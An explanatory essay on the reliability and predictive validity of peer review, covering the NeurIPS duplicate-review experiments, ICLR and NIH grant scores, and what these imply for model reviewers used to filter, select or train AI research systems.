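# How Well Peer Review Predicts Scientific Impact, and What That Means for AI Research Judges

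## Why AI research is scored before its results are known

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it or a funder pays for it. Reviewers read a paper or proposal, write comments and usually give it a score. The score is partly a forecast, because nobody yet knows whether other scientists will use the work, whether its findings will hold up when someone repeats the study, or whether it will matter in twenty years. Reviewers score the work before these things are known because conferences have to settle their programmes and funders have to spend their budgets.

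AI systems that do research have the same problem more acutely. They can propose a hypothesis, write the code, run the experiment and draft the paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that producing a paper is becoming easier than finding out whether it adds reliable knowledge. So developers add a research judge, which is a person, panel or model that scores research before anyone knows how it turned out. Often the judge is a model reviewer, meaning a language model that reads a paper or an idea and gives it a score, a review or a preference. Human peer review has the longest record of any research judge, so it is the obvious place to look for evidence of how far to trust such scores.

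### How people review papers and grants

Machine learning researchers publish their most prestigious work at conferences, and NeurIPS is one of the largest. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 programme, describe its review process in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Each paper went to at least three reviewers and to an area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers. Reviewers scored papers from 1 to 10, with 6 meaning marginally above the acceptance threshold. They also rated their own confidence and ticked a box if they thought the paper might have a major impact. Area chairs and programme chairs then decided which papers to accept on video calls.

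In its 2026 guidelines, NeurIPS asks reviewers about a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality. To assess significance, reviewers have to predict whether other people are likely to use the ideas or build on them. Area chairs then combine the reviews without a formula, and NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells them that their judgement about how to do this largely determines the programme. Reviewing opened on 29 May 2026, and NeurIPS scheduled the decisions for 24 September.

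The number of submissions is large and growing fast. A similar conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), received 19,525 submissions for 2026, up from 11,603 a year earlier. ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, and the conference accepted 27.4% of submissions. The number of reviewers does not automatically grow with the number of papers, since about a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no author who was also a reviewer, according to ICLR.

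Grant reviewers, by contrast, judge research that has not been done yet. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, sends each application to at least three reviewers, who write critiques and give preliminary scores from 1, the best, to 9. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) explains that the panel normally discusses only the better-scoring half of applications. Every member then votes, including those who wrote no critique. NIH averages the votes, rounds to one decimal and multiplies by ten, so an average of 1.34 becomes 13, according to NIAID's *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from one of NIH's institutes. The score represents "impact", which NIH defines as the likelihood that a project will exert a powerful influence on its field. Staff draw up a funding plan from the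 scores, the critiques and the institute's priorities, and the institute's leaders make the awards.

In August 2026, NIH proposed to withhold the final score from applicants and its own staff and report only three broad bands, partly because, it said, scores are "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability". NIH is also short of reviewing time. Its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications under review, with most panels discussing 30–35% of their applications instead of the usual half.

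According to a University of Oregon guide (2020), the NIH panel meets four to five months after the deadline, but the results that would show whether the panel was right take years. Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the 2014 NeurIPS papers after seven years, when they thought the papers had had time to become established. Replication has no timetable, because another team has to decide to repeat the study, find the money and do it, and for many findings no team ever does. Recognition that work was important can take even longer, since the field first has to change because of it.

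### What an AI research system does with a score

Some research can be judged without a forecast. If a mathematician or a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can quickly check that every step follows from the ones before. A proof that passes is correct, though the theorem may not be interesting. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* that rewards from known answers, unit tests and formal checkers have brought large gains in mathematics and coding, but are hard to apply to open-ended tasks such as judging or generating research ideas.

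Testing a drug hypothesis on cells can produce real evidence fairly quickly, but it doesn't show whether the drug will work in patients. Google's Co-Scientist, a system of cooperating language-model agents, proposed drug combinations against acute myeloid leukaemia. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested seven of them on two lines of leukaemia cells. Two combinations worked better than their separate parts would predict in both cell lines, and one did so in neither. Gottweis and colleagues call this validation preliminary. Nature Asia notes that the treatments suggested by Robin, another multi-agent system whose paper appeared in *Nature* alongside Co-Scientist's in May 2026, would also need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Both systems can keep producing hypotheses in the meantime, so there has to be some way to decide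 which ones to test in a laboratory.

A score can do that job in three ways, and they differ in how hard they lean on it.

The mildest use of early scoring is filtering, which removes bad candidates and keeps the rest. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that writes complete machine-learning papers. It searches the literature and drops any idea too similar to published work. Its Automated Reviewer also imitates peer review, writing five reviews under NeurIPS guidelines and then acting as area chair to reach a decision. FARS, a fully automated system from the company Analemma, puts each research proposal through an automated quality gate before running any experiments. If a proposal keeps failing, the system continues with the best draft it has.

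Proposals that pass an automated gate can still lead to papers well below the standard for acceptance. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a deployment that produced 166 papers from proposals that had passed such a gate, in 417 hours and at about $1,120 each. Human volunteers then spent about three weeks writing 282 reviews of 140 of the papers; the other 26 got none. The average rating was 3.17 on a ten-point scale where 6 marks acceptance, and no reviewer gave more than 6. This doesn't prove the gate was useless, since nobody ran the proposals it turned away, and a sound proposal can still become a poor paper if it is carried out badly.

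In best-of-n selection, the system produces n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, so the judge has the harder task of finding the best candidate, not just avoiding the worst. Co-Scientist extends this method with repeated rounds of comparison. Its ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs through simulated debates and gives each an Elo rating, which is calculated from wins and losses as in chess. Another agent reworks the top-ranked hypotheses, and they compete again. Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose the longer the system ran. But the ratings come from Co-Scientist's own tournament, so the rise shows only that its ranking agent rated later hypotheses above earlier ones. On a much smaller set of 11 problems, outside experts preferred Co-Scientist's output to that of other AI systems. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models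 for Scientific Idea Generation* that searching through candidates this way widens the range of ideas without changing the model, but that correctness depends on strong evaluation signals.

In reinforcement learning, the score changes the model itself. The model writes several outputs, the judge scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle repeats many times. The score may come from a rubric reward, which checks an output against a written list of criteria, or from a reward model, which has learned to predict some judgement or outcome. The CycleResearcher system, described in the survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer* (2026), already includes a reward model that imitates human review scores, and Tong and colleagues have built one that learns from citation counts.

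For example, suppose a model reviewer adds half a point to any paper with a lot of tables. If the reviewer is used as a filter, this does little harm, because it only lets through a few weak papers. In best-of-100 selection it matters more, because the top candidates have nearly equal scores and half a point will often decide the winner. Under reinforcement learning, the model writing the papers can learn to put tables in every paper, so the reviewer's bias affects all the research.

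### Agreement and prediction

The damage a judge's errors do depends on how good the judge is, and "good" can mean two things. In an invented example, two judges score five papers from 1 to 10, and each paper's citations are counted seven years later.

| Paper | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Citations after seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 40 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 300 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 20 |
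| E | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Correlation measures how closely two columns of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from 1, when the points lie on a rising straight line, through 0, when there is no linear relation, to −1, when one column falls exactly as the other rises. For each paper, take its distance from the average in both columns and multiply the two distances. Add up the products, then divide by a term that keeps the answer between −1 and 1:

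r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Both judges give an average score of 6. For papers A to E, the products of the two judges' distances from that average are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 4, which add up to 8. Each judge's squared distances add up to 10, so r = 8/10 = 0.8. Here r measures reliability, the extent to which independent judges give the same work the same score.

Predictive validity is how strongly a score given now correlates with a later outcome. For Judge 1 and citations, the same formula gives 60/800, or about 0.08, which is close to zero. The correlation is so low because paper C has four times as many citations as the other papers combined, and Judge 1 gave it an exactly average score.

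Citation counts often include a few enormous values like these, so researchers commonly use rank correlation instead. They replace each number with its rank and apply the same formula to the ranks. Judge 1 ranks the papers A, B, C, D, E, and the order by citations is C, A, D, B, E, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5. For Judge 2 it is 0.1. Researchers can also shrink the large values by taking logarithms, as Cortes and Lawrence did, and on their scale Judge 1's ordinary correlation is 0.33. The same judge and papers can therefore yield 0.08, 0.33 or 0.5, so anyone comparing figures from different studies needs to know which calculation produced them.

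When two of these papers are compared, Judge 1 scores the more cited one higher 70% of the time. Judge 2 does so 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Yet the judges agree with each other at 0.8.

The example also shows that a judge's usefulness depends on the task. Both judges ranked E last, and E received the fewest citations, so either judge could filter out the least-cited paper. But neither would select C, the most cited paper, as the best of the five. Judge 1 would pick A, which came second in citations, and Judge 2 would pick B, which came fourth.

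High agreement, then, doesn't guarantee that decisions are correct. Cortes and Lawrence, who had sent some of the 2014 papers to two separate committees, pointed out that if both committees accepted papers based on how many references they included, the decisions would be consistent but not correct. But when two committees reach opposite decisions on the same paper, at least one of them has made a mistake.

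They add that if a process is going to make errors, it may be better for the errors to vary. A good paper of an unfashionable kind has some chance with a second committee, unless all committees share the same blind spot. It is easy to make a model reviewer give the same answer every time it reads the same paper. If a developer screens every idea with one such reviewer, a good idea that it rejects gets no second chance.

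### What the score is supposed to predict

Researchers have mostly tested scores against three outcomes: citations, successful replication and later importance. Citations are the number of later works that refer to a paper. They are easy to count, but they measure attention from other authors and miss things like adoption in industry or public policy. A replication succeeds when an independent team repeats the study and gets a result in line with the original, though trivial findings can also replicate. Later importance is a field's judgement, years afterwards, that the work changed what people know or do. That judgement comes late and is itself a human opinion with no agreed unit of measurement.

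These can differ, and human review scores do not directly target any of them. NIH asks reviewers about influence on a field. In 2014, NeurIPS asked reviewers for a quality score and asked about potential impact separately. It warned them that one might be high and the other low, for instance when a paper is technically strong but unlikely to lead to much further research. If quality scores fail to predict citations, part of the reason may be that reviewers were asked to judge something else.

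The builder of an AI system has to be more precise about the goal, because training will optimize for whatever the reward measures. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the citations it can expect over all future years, though in practice they use citations from a limited period. Someone else might reasonably want findings that replicate, and would need a different judge. Whoever designs the reward has to choose the outcome first, then find out whether the score still predicts it well enough when used for filtering, selection or training.

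## Measuring how far reviewers agree

The most direct way to test whether two groups of reviewers agree is to give both the same papers without telling them the papers are shared. NeurIPS has done this twice. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence split the programme committee in two and had both halves review 166 submissions. They reached opposite decisions on 43.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received more than five times as many submissions. As Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, they picked 10% of papers at random and made a copy of each. Every copy had its own reviewers and area chair, none of whom knew that the paper had been duplicated. Authors learned of the duplication just before the first reviews came out, when 882 of these papers were still under review.

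| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Split decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Split decisions if both committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In 2014, two NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers they both reviewed. Most submissions are rejected, so two committees would agree on many papers even if they decided at random. Each committee accepted about a quarter of its papers, and if both had chosen at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of them. The real committees were closer to chance than to perfect agreement. About half of the accepted papers would have changed if NeurIPS had rerun the process with different reviewers. The conference's growth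 doesn't seem to have made this worse.

The committees agreed even less about which papers were the best. NeurIPS chooses a small top tier of papers for talks and "spotlights". One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common. Random choices would have had about one in common. In 26 of those 54 selections (48%), the other committee rejected the paper, compared with 51% for papers accepted as ordinary posters. So how highly one committee rated a paper it accepted barely predicted whether the other would accept it. The numbers are small, and Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that chairs also considered how broadly a talk would appeal. Still, best-of-n selection requires a judge to pick the best candidate, which is the task on which these committees did worst.

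To find out why the committees split, the organisers showed area chairs and their seniors the other committee's reviews and got feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right. Some splits arose because one committee found an error in a proof or a close piece of earlier work that the other had missed. In others, the committees disagreed about how valuable a contribution was.

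Carelessness can't explain all of this disagreement, because even people who know the papers intimately disagree. In a parallel survey, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. The blog post *Quick comments on the NIPS experiment* (2014) argues that papers have incomparable virtues that appeal to different people, and that total agreement would be a sign of groupthink. That is a fair defence of a conference programme, which benefits from variety, but it is less help to someone who wants to use one committee's score as a measurement.

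### Separating quality from opinion

NeurIPS already had a model of where scores come from, because it used one to correct for harsh and lenient reviewers. *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014) sets it out. The score that reviewer j gives paper i is the sum of three parts:

y_ij = f_i + b_j + e_ij

Here f is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, b is the reviewer's tendency to score high or low regardless of the paper, and e is that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The post calls f "objective quality", but that term is too strong. The model can only be used to estimate what a paper's reviewers have in common, which might include a preference for whatever is in fashion.

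The model treats each part of a score as a random quantity with its own variance, a measure of how widely it spreads. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024), a talk by Lawrence, gives the fitted variances for 2014 as 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for e. Calibration removes b, leaving a total variance of 1.28 + 1.27 = 2.55. The shared part, f, makes up almost exactly half of that total, which is why Cortes and Lawrence say that about half of a calibrated score is subjective. In the talk, Lawrence also cites the duplicate experiment as support, since the two committees' scores had a correlation of roughly 50%.

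It doesn't back it up, though, because the two halves measure different things. The model's 50% describes a single reviewer. Each committee's score was an average over at least three reviewers, and averaging cancels out some of the personal opinion. If three opinions are independent, their average has a third of the variance, so 1.27 shrinks to 0.42. The correlation between two committees should then be

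1.28 / (1.28 + 0.42) ≈ 0.75

Cortes and Lawrence observed 0.55. The committees agreed a good deal less than the model implies.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the predicted correlation of 0.75 and the observed 0.55. With 166 papers, the 95% confidence interval around 0.55 runs from about 0.43 to 0.65, and the much larger 2021 experiment also found a correlation of 0.586 between the committees' final average scores. Imperfect calibration can't explain the gap either, since leaving all of b in the scores only lowers the prediction to 0.72. If some papers had more than three reviewers, the prediction should be higher than 0.75.

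A better explanation is that reviewers of the same copy have something in common that they don't share with the other committee. The model has no term for this, so its estimate of quality includes it. One possible source is the area chair, who may recruit reviewers with similar tastes. Another is discussion, because reviewers who read one another's comments and then revise their scores will look as though they had reached the same judgment independently.

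There is good evidence from grant review that discussion can increase agreement within a panel while reducing it between panels. In *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) set up four panels with a total of 42 experienced NIH reviewers and filmed them scoring a common pool of 25 cancer research applications. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Among the reviewers assigned to an application within one panel, alpha rose from 0.090 before discussion to 0.553 afterwards. Between panels it fell from 0.231 to 0.095. In one exchange, three reviewers had each settled on a 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score for an application with such serious problems. All three changed to a 5 after this remark, which the other panels would not have heard.

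At NeurIPS in 2021, discussion barely changed how far the two committees agreed. The correlation between them was 0.575 for initial scores and 0.586 for final ones. This fits the explanation, which only needs agreement to rise within each committee, but doesn't prove it. Some authors put more effort into answering the reviewers who already liked their paper, and in 50 cases they commented only on the copy with the higher average score. This could have pushed the two copies' scores apart, but the steady correlation makes that less likely.

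If the whole gap does come from a committee effect, we can calculate the size of that effect from the model. The average of three calibrated scores has a variance of about 1.70, and 55% of that is 0.94. So of the 1.28 attributed to quality in the model, about 0.94 would be quality that a second committee also sees, and the other 0.34 would be specific to the first committee. For a single reviewer, the share of a calibrated score's variance that carries over to another committee would be 0.94 / 2.55, or 37%, so "half subjective" would understate how subjective the scores are.

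### How many reviewers it takes

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the papers themselves. It is stricter than the ordinary correlation. Suppose one reviewer gives three papers 4, 5 and 6, and another gives them 6, 7 and 8. The ordinary correlation is a perfect 1, but the simplest form of the ICC is 0, because the two-point gap between the reviewers is large enough to account for all the differences between the papers' average scores. The ICC suits conferences because different papers get different reviewers, and a paper can draw a harsh one.

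The ICC also depends on how varied the papers are. If the reviewers still differ by two points on each paper but the papers are further apart, one reviewer might give scores of 2, 5 and 8 and the other 4, 7 and 10. The ICC is then 0.8, although the reviewers are no better at judging papers.

Once the ICC for one reviewer is known, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of n reviewers. Write r for the reliability of one reviewer and R for that of the average:

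R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

It is the same calculation that gave 0.75 for NeurIPS: with r = 0.5 and n = 3, R = 1.5 / 2.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, estimated the ICC for 8,655 submissions to ICLR 2025. For a single reviewer it was 0.327. Papers had 4.05 reviewers on average, so the formula gives

R = (4.05 × 0.327) / (1 + 3.05 × 0.327) = 1.324 / 1.997 ≈ 0.663

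About a third of the variation in ICLR's average scores is therefore noise. Even a perfect measure of the quality reviewers share would correlate with the average at no more than about 0.81, the square root of 0.663. A model reviewer whose scores correlated with human scores at 0.8 would be close to that limit, but it still might not predict anything else.

To find how many reviewers a given reliability needs, turn the formula round:

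n = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

For R = 0.9 and r = 0.327, n is 18.5, so ICLR would need 19 reviewers per paper. For its 2026 submissions, that would mean about 371,000 reviews, nearly five times as many as it collected. The first few extra reviewers help the most:

| Reliability of one reviewer | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 | Average of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
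| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The formula assumes that reviewers make independent errors, and NeurIPS 2014 gives reason to doubt this. If 0.34 of the 1.28 variance in apparent quality came from the committee rather than the paper, adding reviewers to each committee would not remove it. The scores of two committees would then correlate at no more than 0.94 / 1.28, or about 0.73, however large the committees were. Averaging also fails to remove any error that all the judges share, which matters for developers who plan to ask one model for many reviews of the same paper.

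### Journals and grant panels

Journal reviewers agree with each other about as much as reviewers at machine learning conferences do. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 70 estimates of reviewer agreement from 48 studies, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average ICC-type coefficient was 0.34, almost the same as for one ICLR reviewer.

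They also report an average Cohen's kappa of 0.17. Kappa measures agreement on categories such as accept and reject, and it subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two NeurIPS committees in 2021 agreed on 77.0% of papers, compared with 64.9% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.34. That is twice the journal figure, but it should be higher because each NeurIPS decision drew on several reviewers and an area chair.

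Among studies of grant review, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) found the least agreement. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, they analysed individual ratings from simulated NIH reviews, in which 43 reviewers scored 25 real applications. They estimated the intraclass correlation (ICC) at zero, with a 95% confidence interval up to 0.14. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed. Other writers have since cited the study as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

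Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) argue in *When zero may not be zero* that this conclusion goes too far. All 25 applications eventually won funding, which puts them in roughly the top 18% of what NIH receives. When proposals are about equally good, the ICC falls even if reviewers are just as careful, because there is little difference for them to agree on. In the invented scores above, the ICC is 0 for the narrow set and 0.8 for the wide one. This effect, called range restriction, causes more trouble when researchers test scores against later results.

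Erosheva and colleagues then looked at preliminary scores for 2,076 NIH applications of every quality. The ICC was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. A smaller set of 72 applications to another biomedical programme gave 0.37 and 0.64. But the estimated ICC for the NIH applications dropped to exactly zero once they kept less than about the top-scoring 69%.

The estimate of exactly zero is partly a result of the statistical method. A variance can't be negative, so when proposals' average scores vary less than noise alone would produce, the standard method sets the variance between proposals to zero. This can easily happen by chance with two or three reviewers per proposal. A Bayesian method, which starts from a range of plausible values, gave low estimates for the same NIH data but never zero.

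The reply refutes the claim that NIH reviewers agree on nothing, but it is less convincing as a full explanation of the original result. Erosheva and colleagues selected the top proposals using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. This removes chance differences between the proposals' average scores as well as real differences in quality, so it brings the estimate to zero faster than selection by an earlier panel would. The 25 applications in the simulated reviews had instead been through an earlier panel.

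Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) avoided part of the problem in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* by including a wider range of quality. They had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers per proposal, and for half the proposals they used an early version that NIH had turned down. Agreement was still poor. An average of three reviewers had a reliability of about 0.2, which by Spearman-Brown means about 0.08 for one reviewer, and reaching even 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. Few of these proposals were among the weakest NIH receives, since all of them eventually won funding and only four had missed panel discussion the first time. The plausible reading of all three studies is that NIH reviewers can tell weak proposals from strong ones moderately well but can barely rank the strong ones.

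Another grant study, *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, reports a similar result. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise did not agree more often. Some of this gap is statistical, because two people will agree less often about a rare category than a common one. The low agreement still matters, because a funder that can pay for only one application in ten has to choose among the top-scoring ones.

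Erosheva, Martinková and Lee point out in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity of grant peer review* that reviewers might be able to rank the best proposals if asked. NIH tells reviewers to use the whole scale for the whole range of applications, which leaves them few numbers for separating the very good from the excellent. Erosheva and colleagues suggest treating the comparison of top proposals as a separate task. There isn't yet enough evidence to tell whether that would work.

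Some funders report high agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme for Research* found it among the experts who judge a large European fellowship scheme, both before and after they met to reach a consensus, and suggests that this may be partly because the proposals were generally strong. Whether this conflicts with what range restriction predicts depends on how agreement is measured. If every proposal is good and every reviewer gives it a high mark, the reviewers' scores will differ by only a point or two, but they can still be useless for telling one proposal from another.

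The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), examined the sources of disagreement in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Average ICCs were between 0.50 and 0.65. Stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and far more of it depended on the particular application or remained unexplained. The NeurIPS result was similar, with the reviewer offset b having by far the smallest of the three variances. Correcting for harsh reviewers takes little effort and is worth doing, but most of the noise remains. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to help, though only a little.

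Reviewers agree more on some criteria than on others. In the study by Forscher and colleagues, they agreed most about the investigator, where three reviewers together reached a reliability of about 0.3. The researchers guess that reviewers were counting past grants and publications, which would give everyone the same answer. Reviewers agreed least about significance, the NIH criterion closest to a forecast of whether the work will matter. It would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5 on that criterion.

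## Testing scores against the results of funded grants

Poor agreement between reviewers limits how well their scores can predict a grant's results. If the average of three NIH reviewers' scores has a reliability of about 0.2, as Forscher and colleagues found, its correlation with any outcome can't exceed √0.2, or about 0.45. The real correlation could be anywhere below that. To find it, researchers have to compare scores with what the grants later produced, and most have used NIH's records.

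Researchers can compare review scores with results only for funded grants, because an unfunded project usually produces no results that anyone can trace to the application. A correlation among funded grants is easy to misread, and two analyses of the same NIH grants show how.

### Two analyses of the same grants

The R01 is NIH's standard grant for a single research project. NIH turns each R01 application's score into a percentile, roughly the percentage of applications to the same panel that scored better, so 0 is the best. *How Effective is Peer Review?* (Li, 2015) describes a study by Li and Leila Agha of 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that built on them.

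Reviewers could look perceptive just by giving good scores to people who already publish highly cited work. A funder could get that information from a CV. Li and Agha wanted to know what reviewers add to it, so they used controls, which means comparing grants that are alike in other respects. Their model is

expected citations = exp(β × percentile + controls)

where β is the proportional change in citations for each percentile point. They added the controls in stages and looked at the effect of a score one standard deviation worse, which is 10.2 percentile points:

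| Grants compared | Fewer citations for a score one standard deviation worse |
|---|---|
| All grants | 18.6% |
| Same panel and year, adjusted for NIH institute | 19.6% |
| Also similar past papers and citations | 15.2% |
| Also similar degrees, experience, past grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | 14.8% |

With every control in place, β is −0.0158, and exp(−0.0158 × 10.17) − 1 gives the 14.8%. The same difference in score went with 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers in the most cited 0.1% for their year. Controlling for the applicants' records removed about a quarter of the relation between scores and citations. The rest reflects either something reviewers saw in the application or something about the applicant that the controls miss, such as a reputation that publication counts don't capture. Controlling for award size left the result almost unchanged, so it doesn't explain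 the rest.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better. It used this cutoff because NIH institutes seldom had the money to fund applications with worse scores, and some stopped near the 10th percentile. Among these grants, percentile scores accounted for less than 1% of the variation in citations (squared correlation 0.0078).

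They also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random grant from the more cited half had a better score than a random grant from the less cited half. The AUC was 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, 334 (17%) produced no citations, although some of those researchers may have forgotten to acknowledge the grant in their papers.

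### How both results can be true

One analysis appears to vindicate peer review and the other to condemn it, but their numbers hardly conflict. A correlation can be written as

r = slope × (standard deviation of scores / standard deviation of citations)

and both sets of grants can be put through this formula, using the raw slopes without controls:

| | All funded grants | 20th percentile or better |
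|---|---|---|
| Citations lost per percentile point | 5.8 | 9.6 |
| Standard deviation of percentiles | 10.2 | 5.6 |
| Standard deviation of citations | 574 | about 605 |
| Correlation | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The correlation was tiny even in the full data. Most of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of statistic. Li and Agha reported how much the average changes with the score, while Fang and colleagues reported how much of the variation between individual grants the score explains. A few grants had thousands of citations, which raised the average to 291, while the median was 116. A 15% change in the average is small compared with that spread.

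Scores can improve a large portfolio of grants even though they predict very little about any one project. Suppose a funder compares two batches of 1,000 grants whose scores differ by one standard deviation. The higher-scoring batch should average about 59 more citations per grant, with a chance error of about 26 in that difference. For two single grants, the expected difference is the same, but the chance error is around 800 citations.

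Researchers disagree about whether scores in the middle of the range predict citations. Fang and colleagues found that grants at the 2nd percentile or better had significantly more citations than the rest, but they could not distinguish grants between the 3rd and 20th percentiles by citations. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) concludes that there is essentially no signal between the 2nd and 20th percentiles. The test is too weak to support that conclusion. Each percentile point contains about 5,000 grants, so the chance error in the citation gap between neighbouring points is about 12, which is more than the gap of 9.6 expected if citations fell steadily as scores worsened. The test would therefore usually find no difference between neighbouring points even if scores predicted citations across the whole range.

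Still, the relation between scores and citations seems steepest among the best-scored grants. Li and Agha found that each percentile point worse went with 2.9% fewer citations among grants at the 15th percentile or better, compared with 1.6% among all grants. This is a little surprising, since reviewers agree least about the strongest proposals. But low agreement only sets an upper limit on how well scores can predict, and a correlation of 0.09 is far below the limit of 0.45.

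Fang and colleagues also suspected that timing produced part of the correlation. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while tighter budgets meant that newer grants needed better percentiles. Those two trends would link good scores to high citations even if reviewers were guessing. The concern is reasonable for their own slope, which they couldn't adjust for year, but it doesn't explain the 14.8%, which comes from comparing grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year.

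### Correcting for range restriction

Range restriction weakens these correlations just as it weakened agreement between reviewers. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) gives an example from Robert Thorndike's work on selecting pilots. Scores on his screening test correlated at 0.64 with finishing pilot school. Among only the 13% of applicants with the best scores, the correlation was 0.18, because the lower-scoring applicants were no longer in the comparison.

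A standard formula estimates what the correlation would be over the whole range. Write r for the correlation among the selected, R for the correlation among everyone, and u for the standard deviation of everyone's scores divided by that of the selected:

R = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For the grants that Fang and colleagues studied, r is √0.0078, or 0.088. Percentiles are spread evenly, so their standard deviation from 0 to 100 is five times that from 0 to 20, and u = 5. Then

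R = (0.088 × 5) / √(1 − 0.0077 + 0.0077 × 25) = 0.44 / 1.089 ≈ 0.40

A correlation of 0.09 among the best fifth of applications is therefore compatible with a correlation of 0.40 among all of them. If the overall correlation were that high, reviewers would be quite good at sorting applications in general but would look almost useless in the range where NIH decides what to fund.

But the formula assumes that the relation is a straight line over the whole range and that outcomes are equally scattered around the line at every score. Citations can't follow a straight line over the whole range. The average funded grant was at about the 14th percentile and had 291 citations. If citations fell by 9.6 for each further percentile point, they would reach zero near the 45th percentile and be negative after that.

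The formula fails even for a smaller extrapolation, from the best 20 percentiles to all funded grants. The standard deviation of scores rises from 5.6 to 10.2, so by the formula the correlation should rise from 0.09 to about 0.16. In the table above it is only 0.10, because the slope flattens as the scores get worse.

The correction can also give too low a figure. If Thorndike's test scores followed a bell curve, correcting the 0.18 would give only about 0.39, well short of the true 0.64. So the true correlation for NIH could be higher or lower than 0.40. That figure shows how much a narrow range of scores can lower a correlation, and it shouldn't be quoted as the predictive validity of NIH review.

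### The grants that should not have been there

A flattening slope might mean that scores stop predicting impact among weaker-scoring applications, or it might come from how NIH chooses which of those applications to fund. Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH office that runs most of its reviews, looked at 39,337 new R01 applications from 2007 and 2008, of which NIH funded 17.4%. It funded about 95% of applications in the top ten percentiles, 57% of those between the 15th and 20th percentiles, and about 3% of those between the 35th and 40th. Around 15% of all awards went to applications that would not have been funded on score alone.

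NIH staff read the critiques and chose these exceptions because they thought the applications were better than their scores. They then negotiated with the applicants to fix the problems that reviewers had raised, which improved the projects but left the scores unchanged. On average, NIH also cut the budgets and shortened the projects, with larger cuts for worse scores. Good picks and repaired designs would make poorly scored grants look better than typical applications with those scores, while smaller budgets would make them look worse.

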